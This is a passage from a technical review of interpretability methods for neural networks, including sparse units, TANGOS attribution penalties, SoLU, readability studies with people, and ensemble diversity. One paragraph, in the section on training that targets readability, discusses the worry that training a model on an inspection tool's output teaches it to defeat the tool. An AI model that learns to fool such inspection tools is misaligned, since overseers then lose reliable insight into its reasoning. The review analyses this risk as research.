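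Earlier comparisons made ordinary units look worse for two reasons. First, they measured the output of an MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of its units. Measuring the activations of the units themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they mostly ranked units by integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats the model's non-linear steps as fixed multipliers and needs one backward pass rather than ten.

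In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of units represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer. This is better evidence than a small circuit alone because it tests what the units do inside the full model.

The finding reduces the need for sparse training but does not remove it. Arora and colleagues count units, whereas Gao and colleagues also made the connections sparse. Each of the 200 units in Llama still takes input from thousands of channels, so nobody could draw the complete circuit as they can for string closing. The faithfulness scores were also measured with nearly everything else ablated, and one person who replied to Drori suspected that cancellations may affect this kind of result too, but had not checked.

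Sparse activations are a compromise. In the story model of Korznikov and colleagues, a median of 12 units was enough to reproduce a single prediction. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", an 11-unit circuit includes a unit for hunger, and reversing that unit's activation made "eat" much less likely. But the model needed eight times as many units per layer as a dense model with the same loss. Within the range they tested, keeping the loss constant while reducing the number of active units from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times the width.

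### A company's claim that readability need not cost capability

The start-up Guide Labs argues that the drawbacks of making a model readable do not grow with scale. Its method uses labelled concepts instead of sparse connections, so its results provide little evidence about weight-sparse models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, a language model whose internal state just before each prediction is expressed as a sum of three parts. The first consists of concepts that the company labelled in the training data, such as "state elections", the second of concepts that the model learned on its own, and the third of whatever remains. Because the last step is linear, each concept's contribution to a prediction can be calculated exactly.

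Guide Labs trained models with and without these concepts over a thousand-fold range of computing budgets. It reports that the concepts raised the loss by a small amount that stayed constant as the models grew. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 for six other models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models differ from Steerling-8B in many ways, so the comparison of losses with and without the concepts is more relevant evidence.

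These are a company's results about its own product, including its own measures of readability. The exact calculation covers only the final step, showing which concepts led to a prediction. The layers that compute those concepts are still an ordinary dense network.

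## Whether sparse, separate units are easier to read

Guide Labs labels many of its concepts in advance, so a reader knows what they are supposed to represent. The units in a TANGOS network have no labels, and someone has to work out what each one does. The penalty is meant to make this easier, but that depends on five assumptions:

1. A person can describe what a unit does if it uses few inputs.
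2. Units with different inputs have different roles.
3. Gradients show which inputs a unit depends on.
4. A unit has the same role on every example.
5. A person can follow how later layers combine the units.

If any of these is false, a network can have sparse, separate attributions and still be hard to understand.

### Few inputs and short descriptions

A unit with few inputs can still be complicated. If its inputs and output are all yes or no, a unit with two inputs could compute any of 16 functions, one with three any of 256, and one with five any of more than 4 billion, most of which have no short description. But a reader can check a unit with few inputs completely, even if nobody can sum it up in a phrase, by writing out its output for every combination of inputs. That table has 32 rows for five inputs and over a billion for thirty. When the inputs are real numbers, a reader can plot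 the output of a unit that uses one or two of them.

A unit can also be easy to describe even if it uses many inputs. For example, a unit that computes the average brightness of an image uses every pixel. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to base64, a way of writing data as a jumble of letters and digits. The word "base64" is enough to describe the unit, although no short list of tokens defines such text. The paper also reports that the unit raises the probability of tokens from mixed-case jumbles and lowers that of common English words, as the description predicts.

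Sparse inputs help most with tables, where every column has a name. In images and text, a readable unit usually responds to a pattern spread over many inputs.

### One unit in a digit network

The only TANGOS unit that Jeffares and colleagues describe in detail seems to detect a pattern of this kind. They trained two convolutional networks on MNIST, each with ten units in its last hidden layer, and applied TANGOS to that layer in one network. They mapped each unit's gradient with respect to every pixel. The ten maps overlapped heavily in the network trained without TANGOS, but were fairly sparse and overlapped little in the network trained with it.

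The comparison is unusually favourable to TANGOS because this hidden layer has no ReLU. We could therefore replace its units with ten different mixtures of them and adjust the outgoing weights so that the network still computes the same function, which we could not do in a layer with ReLUs. Ordinary training does little to favour one set of mixtures over another, so overlapping maps are unsurprising. TANGOS can favour a set with less overlap without reducing accuracy.

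Jeffares and colleagues examined unit 5 on twelve test images. Its activation was strongly positive for images of 0, 2, 6 and 8, strongly negative for 3, 5 and 9, and weaker for the other digits. They concluded that the unit tells a closed loop at the lower left of a digit from an open one. The unit's outgoing weights show how it affects the score for each digit:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
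|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.09 | −0.68 | 1.53 | −1.59 | −0.25 | −0.60 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.74 | −1.76 |

Raising the activation by 1 multiplies the odds of a 2 against a 9 by about 27 (e to the power 1.53 + 1.76). The signs of the weights fit the description, but their sizes fit less well. The largest positive weight belongs to 2, which many people write without a loop, while 6 and 8 always have a loop at the bottom. This mismatch does not refute the description, because the weights also depend on what the other nine units contribute. But the same images also fit a simpler description, that the unit responds to ink at the lower left. The digits 0, 2, 6 and 8 have ink there, while 3, 5 and 9 usually have a gap. Erasing a few pixels to open the loop of a 6 would help decide between the two descriptions, because most of the ink would remain.

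The example shows that TANGOS can produce a unit with a plausible short description, but not how often this happens, because Jeffares and colleagues picked one unit out of ten and did not try to describe any unit of the ordinary network. In a fairer test, people would describe all twenty units without knowing which network each came from, and then predict the units' activations on new images.

### Medical checklists

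*Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming* provides better evidence, because it varies the strength of the penalty. Its method, ProbChecklist, trains neural networks to turn data into yes-or-no items and predicts a positive outcome if enough items are true. The final step is a simple count, so the reader only has to understand the items.

The paper uses hospital records to predict sepsis, hourly measurements to predict deaths in intensive care, and medical abstracts to detect tumours. It applies the TANGOS penalty to the hourly measurements and to an artificial image task, but not to the text. For the text, it lists the words associated with each item. In the sepsis data, each item is a threshold on a single column, which is readable anyway.

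Each example in the artificial task consists of four MNIST digits. The correct answer is positive if at least three of these rules hold: the first digit is even, the second is odd, the third is 4, 5 or 6, and the fourth is 6 or more. The table shows how the penalty affected accuracy.

| Sparsity weight | Overlap weight | Accuracy, two items per digit | Accuracy, four items per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
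| 0 | 0 | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 92.9% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 79.3% | 78.9% |

Without a penalty, the two items for a digit had nearly identical gradient maps, but under the strongest penalty the maps separated. For the second digit, one item seemed to detect a horizontal or slightly curved stroke in the upper half, and the other a vertical stroke in the centre. In the images shown, which include no 1 or 3, both items were true for 5, 7 and 9, and at most one was true for 0, 2, 4 and 8. These results fit the rule that both items are true exactly when the digit is odd. Going by the descriptions, though, a plain 1 would break that rule because it would make only the vertical item true.

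This readability came with a large loss of accuracy. Only 20.4% of the test examples are positive, so always answering "negative" would be right 79.6% of the time, slightly more often than either checklist with the strongest penalty. Those checklists are still more useful than always answering "negative". The one with two items per digit finds 98% of the positive examples, although more than half of its positive answers are wrong. The milder penalties reduce accuracy by at most 2.6 points, and by almost nothing with four items per digit. However, the paper puts the items into words only for the strongest penalty, so it is unclear how much a mild penalty improves readability.

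The intensive-care data gave similar results. Without a penalty, two items learned from the same blood-pressure series had identical gradient maps, and the researchers found the items very hard to explain. With a penalty, a heart-rate item depended mostly on hours 11 to 16 and became false if the heart rate peaked suddenly in that period. The researchers report that readability reduced performance here too, but give no figures. They judged the items by looking at the maps, and did not test whether clinicians would describe them the same way.

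These results support the assumption that separate inputs lead to separate roles, at least when the alternative is two copies of the same item. The assumption is weaker when inputs are correlated, as with several blood tests for the same condition. Separation can also break up a familiar concept. For example, body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, so if weight and height belong to different units, neither unit represents it, and the reader has to find it in a later layer. A mild penalty would still allow one unit to use both features if this improved predictions enough.

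### How gradients can mislead

The evidence from both papers relies on gradient maps. These can miss an important feature because of the saturation problem described earlier, but the opposite mistake is also possible. Consider a unit that computes

h = x₁ + 0.01 · sin(1000x₂)

Its gradient is 1 for x₁ and 10 · cos(1000x₂) for x₂, so the map often makes x₂ look several times more important than x₁, even though changing x₂ can never change the output by more than 0.02.

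*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) tested explanations on simulated users and found a related problem. Some explanations accurately captured a function's small local variations but did not convey its main trend, which the users needed to judge new cases.

An attribution penalty could make gradients less reliable, because the penalty is calculated only at the training examples. Suppose a unit outputs 0 when x is below 0.50 and 1 when x is above 0.51, with a straight ramp in between. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gradient is 0 for 99% of inputs and 100 for the rest. With 50 training examples, there is a 61% chance that none falls on the ramp. The specialization term is then zero, although the unit depends entirely on x. By comparison, the term is 1 on every example for the unit h = x.

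Averaged over all possible inputs, the two units would have the same penalty, since 1% of 100 is 1. The steep unit looks better because the small sample misses the ramp, which would be less likely with more data. This calculation shows only that the penalty permits such a unit, and training may rarely produce one.

Readers can guard against these errors by testing larger changes, such as replacing one feature with its value from another patient and measuring how much the unit's activation changes. Jeffares and colleagues point out that such methods need many passes through the network and are hard to include in training. These drawbacks matter much less for someone checking a finished network. Large changes sometimes confirm the gradients, as they did for nearly all the pairs of features that Farnik and colleagues tested in language models. But a sparse gradient map alone does not establish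 that the other features don't affect a unit.

### SoLU: readable when strongly active

A unit's role may also change from one example to another. The unit max(x₁, x₂) does this openly, because its gradient switches between the two features. It is harder to notice when a unit has one clear role while strongly active and several others while weakly active. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran into this problem with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, an activation function they designed to make language models easier to read. It replaces the sums x₁, …, x_m in a layer with

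SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Large values suppress small ones. A layer with values (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A concept therefore keeps most of its strength if it has its own unit but loses most of it if it is spread over many. This suppression makes activations sparse but doesn't directly affect how many inputs each unit uses.

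On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after it. They compared SoLU models with ordinary models at five sizes, up to about 50 billion weights. Three of the researchers rated 60 units from each model without knowing which kind of model a unit came from. For each unit, a rater spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages in which the unit was highly active. The unit counted as readable if a single rule seemed to explain at least 80% of its strongest activations.

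In the four smaller model sizes, SoLU raised the share of readable units from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without. With 60 units per model, that 9-point gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The raters' standards also differed. One found about 20% of the ordinary models' units readable, while the other two found about 40%.

Layer normalisation is a reason to doubt even the clear improvements. It can magnify weak activations, as in Drori's pruned circuits. For example, it gives the same output for (0.02, 0.01, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 0). Concepts that SoLU has weakened can therefore become strong again before they reach the next layer. The raters looked at activations from before this step. In activations from after it, the researchers found many more examples that did not fit a unit's apparent role, especially among the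 weak activations. One researcher found the same pattern after sorting about a thousand examples for a unit that responds to "left" and "right", although this check was not blind.

Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU makes some concepts easier to read but may hide others. They still considered it an improvement because they could understand many units that they previously could not. In a later note, they were more pessimistic about their measure. They had hoped that a unit with a clear role when it activates most strongly would usually have a clear role in general, but further experiments made this seem less likely, particularly when researchers optimise for clear strong activations.

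### When training targets readability

Training can improve a measure of readability without making the network more readable, as happened with SoLU. The specialization term in TANGOS can fall simply because the attributions shrink, and Drori's pruned circuits reached their targets in ways that the full model did not use. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a strong version of this worry from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He argued in 2025 that developers should never train an AI system on the output of a tool for inspecting its reasoning, because this would teach the system to defeat the tool. The post accepts this argument but defends some exceptions, using human compassion as its example. It suggests that people have an innate reward that responds to their beliefs about a friend's happiness or suffering, as well as to what they see.

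The worry applies only partly to attribution penalties. Even after such training, a unit whose derivative is zero at some point does not respond to small input changes there. But the training can make small derivatives unreliable evidence that a unit has a simple role. Researchers who train on gradients should therefore test readability with a measure that was not part of the penalty.

The method of Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *SAFR*, shows how hard it is to keep the two apart. They trained a one-layer transformer to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An added component identifies the important words. One penalty discourages each important word's vector of activations from overlapping with those of other words, and another encourages overlap between words that attend to each other. The measure of how separate word i is from the rest of the text is its capacity,

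Cᵢ = (hᵢ · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (hᵢ · hⱼ)²

where hᵢ is the word's activation vector. A word whose vector is orthogonal to all the others has a capacity of 1. If one other word has the same vector, the capacity falls to ½.

To test the method, they deleted the 30% of words with the highest capacity and measured accuracy again. As a control, they deleted a random 30%.

| Reviews and model | Full text | Random words deleted | High-capacity words deleted |
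|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, ordinary | 70.2% | 67.1% | 66.2% |
| SST-2, SAFR | 73.0% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| IMDB, ordinary | 80.1% | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| IMDB, SAFR | 78.5% | 75.1% | 50.0% |

Chang and colleagues score each model by the drop from the first column to the last. SAFR scores 17.21 on SST-2 and 28.48 on IMDB, against 4.00 and 3.54 for the ordinary model. Part of the difference comes from the component that identifies important words, which scored 8.12 and 4.87 without the penalties. On IMDB, deleting the high-capacity words left the SAFR model no better than guessing, so capacity picks out words that the classifier needs.

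But the first penalty trained important words to have high capacity, so the test mainly confirms that training worked. It also measures overlap between words rather than between units, and nobody tried to describe what any unit does. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that SAFR does not fully explain how the model reaches its decisions and that the field needs better measures.

### Studies with people

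Controlled experiments have tested whether people understand models better when the models use fewer inputs, but none has tested hidden units trained with an attribution penalty. The largest study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same in every group, so any differences came from the presentation. For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

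People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even worse than people who saw none. This supports the assumption that people understand a function better when it has few inputs, at least when the function is linear and its inputs have familiar names.

Better understanding did not lead to better decisions. People followed the transparent two-feature model no more closely than the opaque eight-feature one, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate. When the model predicted much too high a price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the coefficients corrected the mistake less than people who did not see them. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower apartment prices, had the same results.

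Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, pointing out that an apartment was unusual nearly eliminated the difference between the groups. These results suggest that a readable model can help people catch errors only if they notice when a case is unusual.

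Hidden units are also difficult to read because a reader first has to learn what each one represents. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of such new concepts in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote sets of rules about the food and medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The rules varied in length, in the number of newly defined concepts and in how often the same conditions appeared. Participants used them to predict a recommendation, check one, and decide whether changing an input would make a difference. An earlier version, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), recruited 100 people for each of its six experiments.

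Lage and colleagues found that new concepts affected people's performance more than repeated conditions did, on all three tasks and in both the food and medicine domains. In TANGOS, each specialised unit is a new concept, while two units that share a feature are more like rules that repeat a condition. If the result carries over to networks, the number of units a reader has to learn may matter more than how much the units overlap.

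Newer work suggests that the value of sparsity depends on the reader and on which inputs remain. In the simulations in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, users who could make only a limited mental effort did better with sparse explanations. Users without that limit did equally well with faithful explanations that took more steps to apply. *Clarity* (2026) showed people a colour-coded list of up to 70 concepts that had influenced an image classifier and asked them to judge whether the classifier was right. For one photograph, of a natural history museum, the clearest model listed few concepts, including all five correct ones. Another model listed more concepts, but a smaller share of them were correct.

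Readers also have to follow how the units work together. In the apartment study, eight coefficients were too many for most people to use well, even though the model only added up its inputs. ProbChecklist simplifies this step by counting, but its main digit experiment used 16 items. Elhage and colleagues point out that large language models have millions of units. Even if people could describe every unit, they would need some way to organise the descriptions before they could say anything general about the model.

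## Whether diversity among units explains better predictions

Advocates of sparse, separate units also expect them to improve predictions. Jeffares and colleagues report that TANGOS often lowered the error on new data. They explain this by comparing a network to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Ensembles work best when their members make different errors. They argue that if units depend on different features, their outputs will differ more and the network will benefit in the same way.

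### Units as members of an ensemble

A network with one output usually computes a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer. Jeffares and colleagues treat each of these units as a weak predictor whose outgoing weight determines how much it contributes to the network's prediction. They compare TANGOS to a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that differ partly because each tree uses random subsets of the features.

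The argument rests on an identity from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Let Tₖ be the output of member k, αₖ its weight, f = Σₖ αₖTₖ the ensemble's prediction and y the correct answer. If the weights add up to 1, then

(f − y)² = Σₖ αₖ(Tₖ − y)² − Σₖ αₖ(Tₖ − f)²

In words, the ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus their diversity. To prove it, write Tₖ − y as (Tₖ − f) + (f − y), square it, multiply by αₖ and add up over the members:

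Σₖ αₖ(Tₖ − y)² = Σₖ αₖ(Tₖ − f)² + 2(f − y) · Σₖ αₖ(Tₖ − f) + (f − y)² · Σₖ αₖ

Because the weights add up to 1, the middle sum is f − f = 0 and the last term is (f − y)². Moving the diversity term to the other side gives the identity.

Jeffares and colleagues' definition of diversity requires only that the weights add up to 1, so some can be negative. In that case "diversity" is a misleading name. For example, with weights of 2 and −1 and outputs of 1 and 3, the prediction is −1 and the diversity is 2 · 4 − 16 = −8. Moving the two outputs further apart would make the diversity more negative.

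### What the TANGOS experiments measured

Jeffares and colleagues measured both terms on the Korean weather data. They trained networks with two hidden layers and forced the output weights to sum to 1, which ordinary training does not do. All the regularisers they tried gave a low overall error, but only TANGOS did so by increasing diversity. The others reduced the average error of the individual units instead. Jeffares and colleagues repeated the measurement with more regularisers on the weather data, the chemical accumulation data and a dataset of students' grades.

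These results fit the proposed explanation, but the other regularisers improved predictions without making units more diverse. The identity applies to squared error, so the experiments do not directly cover classification, the task in half of the 20 datasets in the main comparison of TANGOS with other methods.

### More diversity with the same predictions

Diversity alone cannot explain a lower error. The table shows four pairs of members with equal weights and a correct answer of 1.

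| Members' predictions | Average member error | Diversity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 and −99 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 4 and 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The first three pairs are equally accurate, although their diversity ranges from 0 to 10,000. The last pair is more diverse than the second but less accurate. More diversity lowers an ensemble's error only if its members' average error rises by less than the diversity does.

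In a real ensemble this condition often holds, because each member learns to predict the answer by itself and averaging cancels some of their separate mistakes. A hidden unit has no such task. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, where the two features are positive and independent, with equal means and a variance of 1. Two networks, each with output weights of ½, predict it perfectly:

| Units | Cosine of attributions | Average member error | Diversity | Network error |
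|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2x₁ and 2x₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

TANGOS favours the second network, whose units are more diverse, but the two networks make identical predictions on every input. The "error" of the unit 2x₁ is the part of the answer that the other unit supplies. Diversity may therefore rise because the units divide the computation differently, without any improvement in the predictions.

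The measured diversity also depends on the scale of the units. In the pair that outputs 2 and 0 with equal weights, multiplying the first unit's output by 5 and dividing its weight by 5 gives an output of 10 with a weight of 0.1. Rescaling the second unit can raise its weight to 0.9 while its output stays 0. The weights still add up to 1 and the prediction is still 1, but the diversity rises from 1 to 0.1 · 81 + 0.9 · 1 = 9. The same freedom to rescale units weakens the specialization term.

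### Learner collusion

Four of the five researchers behind TANGOS soon described how training can inflate diversity. Their paper, *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023), compared two ways to train an ensemble of neural networks. Independent training minimises the average loss of the members, while joint training minimises the loss of their combined prediction. Joint training seems better because it optimises the prediction that will be used.

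Joint training gave lower accuracy than independent training for all eight image classifiers tested on ImageNet, by 4 to 14 percentage points. For example, five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy with independent training and 62.7% with joint training.

To find out why, they trained ensembles on a mixture of the two losses:

average member loss − β · diversity

Setting β to 0 gives independent training, and by the identity, setting it to 1 gives joint training. Suppose two members predict 1 + t and 1 − t when the correct answer is 1. Their average error and their diversity are both t², so the mixed loss is (1 − β)t². When β is below 1, training pushes t towards zero. When β is 1, the loss is the same for every t, so it doesn't keep the members from drifting apart. When β is above 1, the loss falls without limit as t grows.

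Jeffares and colleagues call such offsetting errors learner collusion. They looked for it in ensembles of small networks on four tables: the weather and chemical data, data on Facebook posts, and measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish. Three results pointed to collusion:

- Diversity stayed low for most values of β and then rose sharply near 1, often far above the ensemble's own squared error.
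- Much of this diversity consisted of constant offsets. Subtracting each member's average distance from the ensemble's prediction typically removed about half of the diversity at β = 1, without changing the combined prediction.
- The members had come to depend on one another. Removing some at random raised the error much more near β = 1 than at lower values.

Collusion does not always reduce accuracy. On the Facebook data, test error hardly changed, which Jeffares and colleagues attribute to one feature containing nearly all the useful information. But on two sets of small photographs, joint training led to a larger gap between training and test loss.

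The units of a single network are like jointly trained members of an ensemble, because the prediction loss depends only on their weighted sum. Offsets that cancel in the sum can therefore also raise the measured diversity of units. The TANGOS penalty does not prevent this, because it does not act on the biases that produce these offsets.

Collusion probably does not explain the whole TANGOS result, since the networks predicted new examples better and collusion generally made predictions worse. But it does make the increase in diversity hard to interpret. Subtracting the constant offsets would show how much of the increase depends on the input, but Jeffares and colleagues do not report this check for TANGOS. The comparison between units and ensemble members is also limited, because independent training works for complete models, whereas training every hidden unit to predict the answer alone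 would defeat the purpose of a hidden layer.

### When encouraging diversity helps

*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) points out that an ensemble cannot outperform each of its members unless they disagree, but more disagreement does not always help. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers while encouraging or discouraging disagreement among their members' predictions. Encouraging disagreement improved ensembles of very small networks but made ensembles of larger ones, such as ResNet-18, worse. Discouraging it usually did not harm the larger ones.

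Encouraging diversity can harm an ensemble of large networks because these networks get most examples right with high confidence. Members can disagree about such an example only if some of them move away from the correct answer, so the average member error rises by more than the diversity. Weak members make more mistakes, so disagreement among them can cancel more errors. A hidden unit is a very weak predictor, so these results are compatible with the explanation offered for TANGOS. However, Abe and colleagues studied diversity in the predictions of complete networks and did not test methods that make gradients differ.

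### Different attributions do not guarantee different outputs

The explanation also assumes that separating the units' attributions makes their outputs more diverse, which is not always true. Units that depend on different but perfectly correlated features can have orthogonal attributions and identical outputs. Conversely, units that output x + 100 and x − 100 have identical attributions, but their diversity is 10,000 when they are weighted equally.

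*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* gives two examples of networks whose errors stayed highly correlated after their input gradients became less similar. The method trains several networks together and penalises the squared cosine between their input gradients. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the penalty reduced the average squared cosine from 0.9 to about 0, but the correlation between the networks' errors was still 0.9. On data about electricity prices, the squared cosine fell from 1 to 0.3, while the error correlation fell only from 1 to 0.9.

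One reason is that gradients partly describe responses to inputs that cannot occur, as with the encoders of two identical features. The paper suggests comparing only the gradient components along directions in which the data vary. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) adds a second penalty for a similar purpose, to keep the gradients themselves aligned with those directions.

### Separate models that extrapolate differently

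Different gradients matter most away from the training examples. If two models fit a training example x equally well, their predictions there are nearly the same. At a nearby point x′, the first-order approximation for model i is

fᵢ(x′) ≈ fᵢ(x) + (x′ − x) · ∇fᵢ(x)

The first term is then the same for both models, but the second depends on their gradients. For example, the functions x₁ and x₂ both equal 1 at (1, 1), but at (3, 1) they equal 3 and 1. Gradient penalties should therefore help more on shifted data than on ordinary test data.

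*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* tested this on five datasets. In the ordinary test, the examples were split randomly into training and test sets. In the shifted test, the networks trained on the half of the examples closest to the average and were tested on those further away. The table gives the AUC of ensembles with and without the gradient penalty.

| Dataset | Random split, no penalty | Random split, penalty | Shifted, no penalty | Shifted, penalty |
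|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Radar signals | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Sonar signals | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Heart scans | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Electricity prices | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

On the shifted data, the penalty clearly helped on mushrooms and radar signals and made little difference on the other datasets. But it greatly reduced the correlation between the members' errors on all five. For sonar signals, the correlation fell from 1 to 0.5 while the AUC stayed the same, so less correlated errors were not enough to improve predictions. The researchers also chose the penalty strength using examples from the shifted half, which someone facing an unexpected shift could not do.

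The penalty's benefit also varied with the amount of data when the paper used hospital records to predict deaths in intensive care. With 1,000 records, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.711, while the best competing method reached 0.697. With over a million records, the AUC was 0.750 with or without the penalty. There are more ways to fit a small dataset, so models with different gradients can all be reasonable. But the benefit of TANGOS may depend less on the amount of data than this result suggests. On a table with 416,188 examples, Jeffares and colleagues found a similar gain whether they used 10%, 50% or all of the training data.

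Networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that predicts the label and ignore others. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained many classifiers on shared image features and penalized the inner products of their gradients, so that some would learn the patterns usually ignored.

Each image combined four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph. All four predicted the label in training, but only one did in each test. The table gives the accuracy of the best of 32 classifiers on each test, where guessing would give 50%.

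| Part that still predicts the label | No penalty | L1 penalty on gradients | Penalty on similar gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7% | 98.9% | 95.6% |
| House number | 50.0% | 49.8% | 81.8% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 50.7% | 69.2% |
| Photograph | 50.1% | 49.9% | 61.1% |

Without the gradient-similarity penalty, all the classifiers relied on the digit. A sparsity penalty did not change this, but penalising similar gradients produced classifiers that used each of the other parts of the image. This is strong evidence that a gradient-similarity penalty can change what models learn, at least when the image contains several separate clues.

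Two tests on more realistic images show where the improvement comes from. One used photographs of people's activities in unfamiliar surroundings, such as climbing on ice after training on climbing on rock. The other, PACS, used three visual styles for training and a fourth for testing. Both tests used 64 classifiers.

| Test | Penalty | Average classifier | Ensemble | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
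| Activities | No | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Activities | Yes | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| PACS | No | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| PACS | Yes | 82.9% | 82.5% | 84.2% |

On the activities, most of the ensemble's gain from the penalty came from better individual classifiers rather than from combining diverse ones. The penalty improved the ensemble by 3.0 points and the average classifier by 2.4. Averaging added 1.1 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it. On PACS, the ensemble trained with the penalty was slightly less accurate than its average member.

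Teney and colleagues want one good model rather than an ensemble. The last column gives results when the best model is chosen by its accuracy on the test data. In practice, choosing it requires information from outside the training data, such as a few examples from the new setting or an expert's knowledge of which features should matter. TANGOS has no selection step, and its output layer learns the weight of each unit from the training data. If a bird's shape and the blue sky behind it predict the label equally well there, separating them into two units does not by itself make the network rely on the shape rather than the sky.

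## Measured accuracy: new data, shifted data and the cost of the constraint

TANGOS improved predictions in Jeffares and colleagues' experiments. It often did much better than a network without a regulariser, but an ordinary weight penalty achieved most of that improvement. Independent evidence is scarce and suggests a small advantage over plain networks. Pretrained models now predict better than both TANGOS and plain networks on most tabular datasets.

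### Twenty small tables

Jeffares and colleagues used 20 public datasets, half for regression and half for classification. If a dataset had more than 1,000 examples, they kept only the first 1,000. They held back a fifth of the examples for the final test and used the rest to train the networks and choose their settings. Every network had two hidden layers of ReLU units.

The comparison covered TANGOS, training with no regulariser, and six other regularisers: L1 and L2 penalties on the weights, dropout, batch normalisation (which rescales each unit's values within a batch), random noise added to the inputs, and MixUp (which trains on blends of pairs of examples). TANGOS had the lowest error on 10 datasets and the second lowest on 6. The table gives each method's average rank among the eight, where 1 is best.

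| Method | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| L1 on weights | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| L2 on weights | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Dropout | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Batch normalisation | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Input noise | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| MixUp | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| TANGOS | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Ranks do not measure the size of the differences. On the median dataset, TANGOS lowered the error by about 13% compared with no regulariser, while the L2 penalty lowered it by about 10%. Compared directly with L2, TANGOS had a median error 2.5% lower, with results ranging from 12% lower on the chemical accumulation data to 10% higher on the Facebook posts data.

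TANGOS beat L2, the strongest alternative, on 16 of the 20 datasets. To check whether this could be chance, Jeffares and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size and compares the total ranks favoring each. One-tailed tests, which check only whether TANGOS is better, gave p-values of 0.006 for regression and 0.026 for classification. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.012 and 0.05, so the evidence is good for regression and borderline for classification.

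### Most individual wins are within the margin of error

Jeffares and colleagues also retrained the networks ten times from different random starting points and reported how much the errors varied. For six of TANGOS's ten wins, the table compares its advantage over the best alternative with the sum of the two methods' margins.

| Dataset | TANGOS | Best alternative | Difference | Sum of margins |
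|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical accumulation | 0.244 | 0.263 (L1) | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Credit approval | 0.369 | 0.402 (L2) | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Boston house prices | 0.166 | 0.183 (L2) | 0.017 | 0.057 |
| Hepatitis C | 0.215 | 0.222 (L1) | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| Wine quality | 0.637 | 0.639 (batch normalisation) | 0.002 | 0.029 |
| Breast cancer | 0.069 | 0.070 (L2) | 0.001 | 0.033 |

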